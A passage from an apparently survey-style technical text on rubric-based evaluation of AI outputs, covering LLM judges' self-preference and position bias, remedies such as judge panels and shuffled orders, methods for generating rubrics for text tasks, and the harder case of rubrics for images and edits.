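Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats on IFEval, using the nine open-weight judges. In every format, the judges saw the same criteria. They either checked them one by one, checked them all in one call, estimated what fraction a response met, or chose between two responses. Self-preference was clearly worst in the pairwise format. Checking criteria reduced self-preference no more than estimating the fraction did, so the advantage over pairwise grading seems to come from seeing one response at a time, not from judging each criterion separately. Checking criteria one by one produced slightly more self-preference than checking them together.

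Because no program can check HealthBench's criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different families as a reference. They measured how far each judge's scores for each model departed from that reference, after subtracting the judge's general leniency or strictness. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, but it is a small model that agreed with the reference on only 71% of criteria, and few developers would choose it to grade medical advice. GPT-5, a more realistic choice, gave itself 4.6 extra points. The other ten judges ranged from −2.1 to +2.6, and five of them marked themselves down. Self-preference therefore varies by judge, and developers have to measure it for the one they use.

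These figures may be too low, because the reference panel includes a member of every judge's family. When the researchers removed the judge's family from the panel, GPT-5's self-preference ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

Self-grading raised the odds of an undeserved pass about twice as much for criteria on emergency referrals and global health as for criteria without a theme. The effect was even larger for communication criteria, but that estimate is very uncertain. Negative criteria added about 8% to the odds. Criteria on instruction following, which are easier to verify, showed no such increase.

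### Position

A judge that uses a rubric to choose between two responses or two images can still favour one because of its position. Even a prompt with a single response lists the possible scores, and often several criteria, in some order.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat choosing a score as a multiple-choice question. A typical prompt describes what a summary must be like to earn each score from 1 to 5. They arranged these descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Because the bias differs between models, no single fixed order can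 suit every judge.

A yes-or-no scale does not reliably reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine score options, and for five of their six judges the bias was weakest with three or five. Gemma-3-27B's bias was more than twice as strong with two options as with three. However, these were shortened versions of a quality scale, and a factual criterion such as "lists the warning signs" may be less affected.

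The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores several in one call. Xu and colleagues tested ten criteria, six for short stories and four for summaries, with each of the six judges. In 58 of the 60 pairs of criterion and judge, the score depended on the criterion's place in the list. On a five-point scale, Qwen3.5-9B scored stories about half a point above its average for engagement when that criterion came first, and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth. The largest difference between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.8 points.

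Shifts of this size can change which response ranks first. On three datasets with four candidate responses per prompt, Xu and colleagues ranked the candidates by their scores with the score options in the usual order, then by their average scores over ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall lean, changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts. This can happen because a judge may favour score options listed early on some prompts and late on others, so the effects cancel out in the average but still alter individual rankings. Some of the changes may also be broken ties, since a single order gives mostly whole-number scores and an average over ten does not. In either case, if a developer trains on the top-ranked response, the order of the score options can affect which response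 is used.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to let several judges vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel with one judge from each of five families and took the majority verdict on each criterion. On LiveCodeBench, they compared each member's self-preference ratio with the panel's ratio for the same model's outputs:

| Model whose code is graded | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio for the panel |
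|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A ratio below 1 means the panel overlooked this model's failures less often than those of unrelated models. The reductions for the first four models are statistically clear. On IFEval, the panel reduced GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10, but no change there was large enough to rule out chance. The panel was at least as accurate as its members.

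Voting removes errors that one judge makes alone, but not those that most of the panel shares. The five judges tended to make the same mistakes, even on tests that every model's code had failed. GPT-5's remaining 4.2 may therefore reflect bugs that are hard for every judge to see, as well as bias. Choosing a panel is also less simple than picking the best judges. Pombal and colleagues credit accurate judges with most of the benefit, but the regression they cite predicts the members' individual ratios, and more accurate members had higher ratios, with GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench the extreme case. A panel of five also needs five times as many calls as a single judge.

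Developers can also drop criteria on which judges disagree. On IFEval, the average self-preference ratio of the 12 judges fell as Pombal and colleagues removed criteria with low agreement, though they show this only as a curve, without exact figures. But judges may disagree on a criterion because it is vague or because it is difficult and important. A medical rubric that lost its contested criteria on emergency referrals would give more consistent scores but miss some of the most dangerous failures. The filter also keeps any criterion on which all the judges make the same mistake.

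For position bias, averaging over a few orders works well and costs less than a large panel. Xu and colleagues compared ten readings with the score options in different orders with ten in the usual order, and checked both against human ratings. Varying the order improved agreement with people in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset and never clearly reduced it. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Three orders produced 70% of the gain and five produced 87%, whereas reading the same order ten times produced only 8%. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set. Judges with little bias gained little, so a developer might test a judge for position bias first and add readings only if the bias is substantial.

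Shuffling the criteria helped in six of 12 combinations. The largest improvement was for GPT-OSS-20B on stories, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem entirely, but it costs somewhat more and, going by the IFEval results, comes with slightly more self-preference.

Changing the prompt reduced the bias much less. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the options, the bias fell by 1%. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%, and rewriting the list of scores as continuous prose increased it by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias the most, by about a third.

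## Generating a rubric for each text task

Those remedies change how a judge applies a rubric but do not improve the criteria, and in *RubricBench* model-written criteria were much worse than expert-written ones. Experts cannot write a rubric for every prompt in a training run, so researchers have tried to get language models to write better criteria, mostly by giving the rubric generator something besides the prompt. This extra input may be a sample answer, a labelled pair of answers, a code repository, web pages or the policy's latest outputs.

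Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a generated rubric. Its criteria should reflect expert knowledge, cover the main aspects of quality, carry weights that match their importance, and make sense on their own, so that a judge can check each one without knowing the field. The last requirement rules out criteria such as "Gives the correct dose," which a judge can check only if it already knows the dose.

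### The prompt alone

In the simplest method, a model receives the prompt and returns a weighted list of criteria in one call. For the fever question, it can list accuracy, clarity and caution. But those criteria fit any medical question, and most answers from a modern model meet them. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this problem "rubric drift". Without an actual answer as input, the generator writes criteria that are generic, made up or unrelated to what models produce.

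The generator also tends to take the prompt literally. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The prompt-based rubric gives the most weight to listing all the companies, which no single answer can do. A few confident paragraphs on Apple and Amazon passed the rubric, while an answer that admitted the problem and proposed a narrower scope would lose points.

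Generic criteria make even human-written rubrics less effective. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics of different breadth and found that those specific to the query were best at identifying the better response.

A prompt-only rubric can still be better than none. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini raised a Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judge's average accuracy over ten test sets from 64.9% to 71.3%. Nearly half of that gain came from a single set on following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. The prompts in that set already state the criteria, so the generator only has to copy them. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

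Giving the rubric generator one sample answer raised accuracy by 11 to 13 points for all five models that Fu and colleagues tested. Each model acted as both generator and judge on RewardBench 2, where a judge has to score the correct answers above all the wrong ones. The sample came from the same model that wrote the rubric, so it contained no new knowledge. It probably helps by showing the generator what an answer to the prompt looks like, and therefore what to check.

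### Contrasting better and worse answers

Given two answers and a label marking the better one, the generator can look for criteria that explain the preference. If the better answer about a fever lists warning signs and the worse one doesn't, "lists the warning signs" is an obvious candidate. OpenRubrics builds a training set from such contrasts.

Liu and colleagues start with existing preference data. A language model reads the prompt, the responses and their ranking, then writes a rubric of hard rules, which the prompt states, and principles, which are qualities that seem to explain the ranking. As a consistency filter, the same model judges each pair again using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the label. When a prompt has more than two ranked responses, they keep the rubric if the model judges at least half of the pairs correctly, and only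 those correctly judged pairs stay in the data.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B on the result, one as a generator and one as a judge, and call the pair Rubric-RM. Because the generator learned from the contrasts during training, it can write a rubric for a new task from the prompt alone, without labelled answers.

Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on the same ten test sets. The best rival of similar size, RM-R1-7B, scored 61.7%, but it was built on an older Qwen model. A fairer baseline is Qwen3-8B prompted to write a rubric and judge with it, which scored 57.7%. That 12.4-point gap combines the effects of contrast, filtering and fine-tuning both models, and the paper does not separate them. The advantage was smaller when Rubric-RM was used to train another model. Training a Qwen2.5-7B policy on Rubric-RM's preferences raised its HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while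 training it on preferences from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, raised it to 22.5.

The consistency filter can let useless rubrics through. With only one pair, a useless rubric has an even chance of passing if the judge guesses, and a better chance if the judge would have picked the right answer without it. The filter also can't correct a bad label. If annotators preferred an answer because it was longer, a rubric that rewards length will pass. The labels for the medical and science data came from two scalar reward models rather than people, so those rubrics explain the preferences of the kind of model that rubrics are meant to improve on.

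Later methods vary how they contrast responses. *CDRRM* (2026) first writes a structured profile of each response, then a concise rubric that explains the difference between the profiles, and applies a similar filter. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) needs no preference data because it generates the answers it compares from a single query. When its RM-Bench tests paired a short good answer with a longer or more heavily formatted bad one, accuracy generally fell, most sharply for chat and safety prompts. It fell less with rubrics developed by comparing alternative responses than with rubrics developed without them.

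### Compressing many rubrics into one

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also learns from preference pairs, but it trains no model and produces one rubric for all prompts. Its method, Auto-Rubric, shares its name with other, unrelated methods.

For each pair, a model proposes a rubric that explains the preference, and a judge applies it to the pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. The resulting criteria go into a pool. Many of them overlap. For example, one pair may produce "cites reliable sources" and another "supports claims with references". The next step therefore selects a small set with as little repetition as possible.

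To measure repetition, Auto-Rubric converts each criterion into an embedding, a vector that points in a similar direction for similar meanings. It then computes the set's coding rate:

$$C = \frac{1}{2} \log \det \left( I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n} E^\top E \right)$$

Here n is the number of criteria, the columns of E are their vectors, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. Roughly, C is large when the vectors point in many different directions. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at a right angle to the first, raises it to 1.10. Adding a copy of either criterion to that pair lowers the rate to 1.07, because n grows but the range of meanings does not.

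The algorithm repeatedly adds the criterion that raises C the most. It works through the preference data in batches of ten pairs and stops after two batches in a row bring almost no gain. In the main experiment it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria left. A model then grouped these under five broad headings.

With this rubric, a Qwen3-8B judge improved from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. The judge already scored 74.4% without the 70 pairs, so they did not replace those 26 million. A larger Skywork training run, on a Llama model, reached 86.5%. Other short guides did nearly as well as Auto-Rubric. The same judge scored 78.9% with a human-written prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark and 79.7% with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method of extracting principles from preferences. With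 Qwen3-32B as the judge, both slightly beat Auto-Rubric on RewardBench 2, although Auto-Rubric had the higher average over four benchmarks. The rubric raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on RewardBench 2 only from 86.7% to 86.9%.

With the 32B judge, selecting criteria by coding rate gave 82.3%, compared with 79.1% for selecting them at random. Generating each rubric in one pass, without checking and revising it, gave 79.8%.

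There is also some evidence that the rubric resists style bias. Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on preferences from the rubric-guided judge and compared its answers with a reference model's on Arena-Hard. The policy won 54.2% of comparisons, and 57.0% after a statistical correction for length and formatting. The win rate of a policy trained on an earlier Skywork model's preferences fell from 55.1% to 50.3% after the same correction. The learned rubric rewards "clarity" and "conciseness," among other qualities, which may explain the difference.

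A shared rubric is easy to use and inspect, and it can reward factual accuracy. But it is general by design, so it can't specify which facts a particular answer must contain, such as one about a feverish toddler.

### Several models and several roles

RubricHub instead writes long, instance-specific rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, separately draft criteria from the prompt, a reference response and a set of principles for good criteria, such as testing only one thing at a time. A model then merges their lists, removing repetition and conflicts. Finally, a model analyzes two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle an edge case in linear time. The final rubrics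 for medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria.

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested each stage by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the resulting rubrics and measuring its scores on two medical benchmarks:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| One model's rubrics, written directly | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference responses and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
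| With several models' criteria merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on rubrics at all. Training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 writes directly raises the HealthBench score by 38 points. Each of the other three stages also helps, and together they add 5.3 points.

Another experiment kept the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset and replaced only the rubrics. The same base model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. This comparison is cleaner than most, but o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the old rubrics, so part of the gain may come from using newer models to write the new ones.

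In RubricHub's best-known result, its 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2, but GPT-5's score came from outside reports rather than the same test run. With rubric-based reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 66.2. It reached 69.3 only when it was first fine-tuned on 30,000 examples with responses written by GPT-5.1.

Searching for harder criteria risks penalizing good answers, because a feature of two excellent answers may not be one that every excellent answer needs. For example, a user who asks for a short script may not care whether it runs in linear time, but a rubric that requires linear time will still take points from the policy if the script is slower.

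Multi-Role Rubric Generation, the method in *Many Voices, One Reward*, gets varied criteria from a single model by giving it five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model takes the prompt and a sample response and writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. The method pools the lists and scores each response with a weighted sum. For the NASDAQ question, the pooled rubric gave credit for acknowledging that the request was too broad and for setting a scope.

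GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.5% on RewardBench 2 with these rubrics and 64.4% with a rubric from one general-purpose prompt that also included a sample response. The gain might have come simply from having more criteria, so Fu and colleagues ran the general-purpose prompt five times and pooled the results. With Qwen2.5-3B, the pooled rubrics scored 43.9%, compared with 51.2% for the five roles. Removing any one role usually changed accuracy only moderately, so the choice of roles seems to matter less than having several.

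The baselines are suspiciously low, though. On JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two answers, some scored between 31% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as mistakes. If so, some of the gain may come from more varied criteria breaking ties rather than from better judgements of pairs that a simpler rubric already separated. Breaking ties is still useful in GRPO. Training on 2,000 chat prompts with the multi-role rubrics raised a Qwen2.5-3B policy's score on HealthBench-Hard from 25.6 to 32.1, which was 3.4 points higher than with the single-prompt rubrics.

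Auto-Rubric removes overlapping criteria as redundant, while Fu and colleagues' multi-role method deletes only exact copies, on the grounds that a point several roles raise independently is probably important. That argument is weaker when one model plays all the roles, because it may produce the criteria it tends to favor again in different words, and each rewording adds to the total weight of the same point.

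### Research before writing

A rubric generator can also gather information before writing the criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the task is to fix a bug in an existing software project, and an AI agent explores the code repository before writing the rubric. Its criteria can refer to the particular functions and conventions that a correct patch has to respect, whereas a model given only the bug report might ask for a patch that solves the problem and breaks nothing else. A judge scores each proposed patch against the rubric without running any tests, which avoids having to set up a working copy of the project.

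The evaluation used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with hidden tests. A model wrote several patches for each bug, and the rubric scores determined which one to submit. The submitted patches solved 54.2% of the bugs when Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote them and 40.6% when Qwen3-32B did, at least 3.5 percentage points more than with the strongest alternative selection method. Because the percentages also depend on the model that writes the patches, only the gain shows how much the rubric helped. When Raghavendra and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that exploring the repository was essential for specific, unambiguous criteria.

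*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to open questions. Its generator searches the web over several rounds, using the results of each round to choose the next search. It looks for what an answer should contain and what answers commonly get wrong, rather than for the answer itself. It then turns its findings into equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, including negative ones such as "the response should not claim that standard attention is O(n log n)". The criteria therefore give the judge the facts it needs, but an error in a source can become a requirement.

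DR-Rubric-8B is an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with rubrics that GPT-5 researched and wrote. It scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, a test of long answers to scholarly questions, and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench. The best baselines scored 3.8 and 3.2 points lower. DR-Rubric-8B used 1,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, while the baselines that also used reinforcement learning needed 25,000 to 90,000. But the systems also differed in base model and in the fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning, so better rubrics are only one possible explanation.

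Mei and colleagues also had the policy take over the research and rubric writing for its own next round of training. After one round, it did better than the GPT-5 version on tests of expert knowledge and reasoning but worse on research tasks. Two more rounds recovered much of that loss and raised its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 84.0 to 85.3. By then the policy had trained on its 1,000 prompts three times, while the GPT-5 version had gone through only one such stage, so the comparison does not show that the policy writes better rubrics than GPT-5.

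### Training the generator and the judge together

OpenRubrics trains a generator to imitate rubrics that passed a filter. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a generator when its rubrics lead to correct verdicts. Its system, Rubric-ARM, has two Qwen3-8B models that first learn the basic format from examples and then take turns training on preference pairs.

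When it is the judge's turn to train, the generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt. The judge uses that rubric to compare two responses and earns a reward of 1 if it picks the response labeled as better, plus a small reward for addressing every criterion. When it is the generator's turn, the judge stays fixed and the generator writes several rubrics for a prompt. The judge applies each rubric to the same pair of responses, and a rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to pick the response labeled as better. GRPO updates whichever model is being trained.

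Training the rubric generator and the judge in turns keeps one fixed while the other learns. If both changed at once, a wrong verdict could come from a bad rubric or a bad judge, and neither model would get a clear training signal. The judge trains first because an unreliable judge would reward rubrics almost at random.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten test sets used for Rubric-RM, which averaged 70.1%. Both systems build on Qwen3-8B, so this is one of the fairer comparisons between methods. Training the generator first lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4%, but most of the drop came from one set on precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Accuracy changed much less on the other nine sets, and it improved on two of the chat sets and one general preference set.

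Rubric-ARM compares responses in pairs, but GRPO needs a score for each one. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore have the policy write one baseline response per prompt and compare every other response with it, in both orders. A response scores 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it loses both. Training this way raised a Qwen2.5-7B policy's average score across instruction-following and chat from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the reward model.

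Rubric-ARM's generator is not given the responses, so it cannot leak the label to the judge through the rubric. It can still learn criteria that predict the labels but are not sensible, because the reward depends only on whether the judge's verdict agrees with the preference data.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

A rubric that separates good answers from bad ones early in training may stop doing so later. Once every answer to the fever question lists the warning signs, the criterion that checks for them adds the same amount to every score and no longer affects the GRPO update. Several methods therefore revise the rubric as the policy improves.

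Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, do this without retraining the generator. They give it a memory of criteria that have worked before. The main experiments used Qwen3-32B as the generator, GPT-4o as the judge and Qwen3-8B as the policy:

1. Take eight questions with expert answers, and sample four answers to each from the policy.
2. Show the generator a question, its expert answer and the four samples, and have it write criteria that explain what the expert did better.
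3. Have the judge check each criterion against all five answers. The criterion's reward is the expert's mark minus the average mark of the samples.
4. Sort the criterion into a category, such as formatting or directness, and store it in memory with its reward.
5. After all eight questions, stop showing the generator the expert answers. It now sees the samples and the best criteria from every category in memory. The judge still uses the expert answers to test what it writes.
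6. When the rewards level off, train the policy with rubrics from this generator, sample new answers from the trained policy and repeat the process with those.

If the expert's answer and one of the four samples meet a criterion, its reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If all five answers meet it, the reward is 0. If the expert's answer fails it and two samples pass, the reward is −0.5, so a criterion that penalises the expert's answer falls in the ranking. When the judge gives graded marks, the method also subtracts a penalty if the marks vary across repeated checks.

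Step 5 is necessary because new prompts have no expert answer. In one run on summaries of US government reports, the generator first wrote a narrow criterion against "specific funding figures", which scored 0.17. It later replaced this with a broader criterion against adding numbers or examples that aren't in the source report. The broader criterion scored 0.50 and also applied to other reports.

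Step 6 exposes what the rubric has missed. For medical questions, the highest-scoring criteria in memory at first included avoiding markdown and keeping to a single paragraph, because the expert answers happened to have these features and the policy's did not. Training on these rubrics made the policy's answers harder to distinguish from the experts' by such features. One question concerned a patient whose stroke symptoms had begun five hours earlier. The policy's new answer was detailed and plausible, but it did not clearly explain why removing the clot mechanically was better than dissolving it with a drug, which generally works best within about 4.5 hours. The generator then wrote a criterion on whether the answer compares the recommended treatment with the alternatives, and this criterion scored 0.58.

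To test the rubrics, Xu, Potje and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them and had o4-mini compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, using the expert answer as the standard. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Source of rubrics | Medical questions | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues' dataset | 49.6% | – |
| Prompting with a few examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
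| SibylSense without step 6 | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| SibylSense with step 6 | 60.6% | 52.9% |

Refreshing the answers helped on medical questions and made almost no difference on reports. The result for Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics looks odd, since the same kind of rubric considerably raised HealthBench scores in their own experiments, but this test differs in that it rewards closeness to the expert answers. SibylSense selects criteria by how well they pick out expert answers, including by their formatting, so part of its lead may come from learning the style of those answers.

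Other methods use different signals to decide when a rubric should change. *DR Tulu* has a language model propose new criteria from the policy's current answers, then keeps a fixed number of them, choosing those whose scores vary most between answers. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) compares two of the policy's outputs and adds a criterion only if at least one has a clear fault and the existing rubric doesn't distinguish between them. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy itself learns to write new criteria alongside its answers, while a set of base criteria stays in place.

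*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds criteria on a fixed schedule instead. For creative writing, training starts with one criterion, how well the story fits the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, including plot coherence, character depth and thematic subtlety. On HealthBench the interval is 50 steps. The newest criterion always has half of the total weight, and the others share the rest equally. With five criteria, each older one has a weight of 12.5%. With 13, each has about 4%, so by the end a story that doesn't fit the prompt loses very little for it, unless the other criteria also penalise it. The schedule emphasises one new criterion at a time, but it adds the next after a set number of steps whether or not the policy has learned the last one.

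Training can also make the criteria easier to check. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracked a generator's rubrics for 100 fixed prompts between steps 50 and 700. The share of criteria that were only a label, with no description of what to check, fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, while the share that stated a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For a geometry problem about a rectangle, the early rubric mostly checked the outcome, and a later one gave the area equation that a correct solution should reach. Such criteria come closer to meeting Gunjal and colleagues' requirement that a judge can check each item on its own. However, these counts measure changes in wording, not whether the scores became more accurate.

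### Why the gains are hard to compare

Results on the same benchmark may not be comparable across papers. On RewardBench 2, Xie and colleagues report 74.4% for Qwen3-8B without a rubric, while Fu and colleagues report 52.3% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with one. Xie and colleagues' judge compares responses directly. Fu and colleagues' judge scores each response alone and must score the correct answer above every wrong one. Liu and colleagues use only two parts of the benchmark. Because of these differences, the size of a gain in one paper is a poor guide to the size of a gain in another.

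The same problem appears with trained policies on ResearchQA. DR-Rubric-8B scored 73.7, at least 3.8 points above every baseline in its own paper, including DR Tulu. But the RubricHub paper cites an outside report that gives DR Tulu 74.3, which would put it ahead of DR-Rubric-8B. The RubricHub paper also reports 83.5 for its own 4-billion-parameter model. Mei and colleagues ran all their systems with a simulated search engine, which may have lowered the scores. RubricHub takes some of its training questions from ResearchQA.

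*Rubricon* (2026) runs several generators on the same prompts, which removes many of these differences but not all. On HealthBench, the physicians' rubrics averaged 14.7 criteria, compared with 7.9 for OpenRubrics, 24.1 for an agent-based generator and 23.4 for Rubricon's own method. The number of criteria affects the test on *RubricBench*, where *Rubricon* counts a comparison only if the two responses' scores differ by more than 0.10. If the criteria are equally weighted, responses must differ on only one criterion in a rubric of seven, but on three in a rubric of 20. Of 3,441 comparisons, 2,133 remained for OpenRubrics and 1,576 for the agent-based generator. Each generator's accuracy is therefore measured on a different set of pairs, which leaves out any hard pairs that its rubrics fail to separate.

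## Why rubrics are harder to write for images, video and sound

The rubric for three pigeons on a red bicycle was easy to write because the prompt contains most of it. A language model only has to split the sentence into parts and turn each part into a yes-or-no criterion. Few visual tasks are that easy to write rubrics for. The right criteria vary from prompt to prompt, and some of what makes a picture good is hard to describe. An edited picture also has to keep everything the user did not ask to change. Even with the right criteria, a vision-language judge can get a plain fact about a picture wrong.

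### What matters changes with the prompt

The right criteria for an image depend on the prompt. "The face and hands have natural proportions" suits a portrait photo, but for "a cubist portrait of a cellist" it penalizes every picture that gets the style right. A rubric for a shop sign should check the lettering, and one for a still life with seven lemons should check the number of lemons.

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, measured how much rubrics vary in practice. RubricRM is an image reward model that writes a few weighted criteria for each prompt and then scores two images against them. Kan and colleagues had it write five rubrics per prompt, matched the criteria in different rubrics by meaning, and calculated how similar they were:

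| Rubrics compared | New images | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, written again | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Different prompts of the same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Prompts of different types | 0.563 | 0.612 |

The rubrics do adapt to the prompt, since similarity for new images falls by 0.166 when the prompt changes. But changing the type of prompt lowers it by only another 0.034, which suggests that many of the same criteria apply to almost any picture. Part of the similarity may come from the measure, because it pairs the closest criteria and Kan and colleagues report no score for unrelated ones.

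Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics for the training data, and Kan and colleagues sorted the criteria into groups. For new images, that core includes visual quality (17.9% of all criteria), the accuracy of the main subject (14.9%) and the scene or background (11.8%). Lettering accounts for only 1.9%. With an average of 3.9 criteria per rubric, that is about one rubric in 13, close to the 6.5% of prompts that involve lettering. When a lettering criterion appears, it carries about a third of the weight on average, so the part of a rubric that varies can decide the score on a particular prompt even though it is small across all prompts.

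In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in computer-vision papers, which often show the outputs of several methods side by side and state which looks best in some respect. From 9,228 such claims, they built a vocabulary of 51 criteria that covered 96% of the figures they annotated. The most common criteria differed by field. Three criteria about the form of objects made up 57.8% of the claims in 3D reconstruction, while one criterion about matching the prompt made up 30.2% in image generation.

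The criteria also depend on which model writes them. When Kan and colleagues had Gemini, Claude and GPT models write rubrics for the same 400 comparisons, on average only about half of the criteria overlapped between any two models.

### Quality that is hard to put into words

Suppose the prompt is "a candid photo of a grandmother laughing at her birthday party". "The laugh looks natural" is a fair criterion, but it leaves the judge to decide what counts as natural. "Her mouth is open and her eyes are narrowed" is easy to check, but a grimace of pain would also pass. People can often pick the better of two such photos at a glance without being able to state a rule that explains their choice.

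*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to put visual criteria into words. The researchers held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu about AI-generated pictures of six objects that matter to them. Participants remarked, for example, that a generated guide cane looked like a walking stick. The researchers turned such reactions into lists of visible features, which for the cane included no curved handle, no wood, some white sections and a tip at the bottom.

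GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also wrote rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker required a "display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment, its criteria largely matched the community's. Newer models may well do better on all three.

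The community rubrics also had limits. When a researcher applied them by hand, the results matched the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop images, but those same images had shaped the rubrics. Participants disagreed with one another on a third of the images.

Another approach is to write the criteria after looking at the picture. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), GPT-5.4-Pro receives both the prompt and the generated image before it writes a rubric, so it can add a criterion about fingers if a hand has six. But two pictures for the same prompt then get different rubrics, which makes their scores harder to compare. GPT-5.4-Pro could also choose criteria that favour or penalise the particular image. To limit this, the benchmark hides which system made the image, and a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does all the grading.

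### Edits must leave the rest alone

A rubric for an image edit has to separate the changes that follow from the request from those that don't, and the things to preserve appear in the photo rather than in the instruction. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a house and asks for a red door. An edit that also removes the house number and turns the sky pink still meets the criterion "the door is red". Adding "nothing else has changed" would penalize a correct edit in which the door's reflection in a wet step also turns red.

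In one of Kan and colleagues' examples, the task is to make a kindergarten poster built around a photo of a toy airplane, with four pieces of text in set positions. Both candidates had all four texts spelled correctly and in the right places, but one also had labels reading "Black" that pointed at the propeller and wings. A checklist based only on the instruction would not have covered these extra labels. RubricRM's rubric included a criterion on preserving the original airplane, and the poster with the labels scored 2 out of 4 on it.

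Criteria about preserving the source image are the largest group of edit criteria in RubricRM's training data, at 20.9%. Preservation is also harder to judge than whether the edit followed the instruction. Kan and colleagues tested four leading commercial models on 3,072 human-labelled pairs of edits. The models picked the edit that better followed the instruction 81% to 88% of the time, but picked the one more consistent with the source only 63% to 72% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. To check consistency, a judge has to compare two whole images and notice differences that nobody listed. People may also disagree more about consistency, which would explain part of the gap.

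### Correct criteria, wrong verdicts

For the prompt "a photo of a braille notetaker", a rubric should require the dots to form valid braille cells. This criterion is correct, but GPT-4o could not apply it. When Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o check the criterion on 50 generated images, it agreed with a human annotator only 39% of the time.

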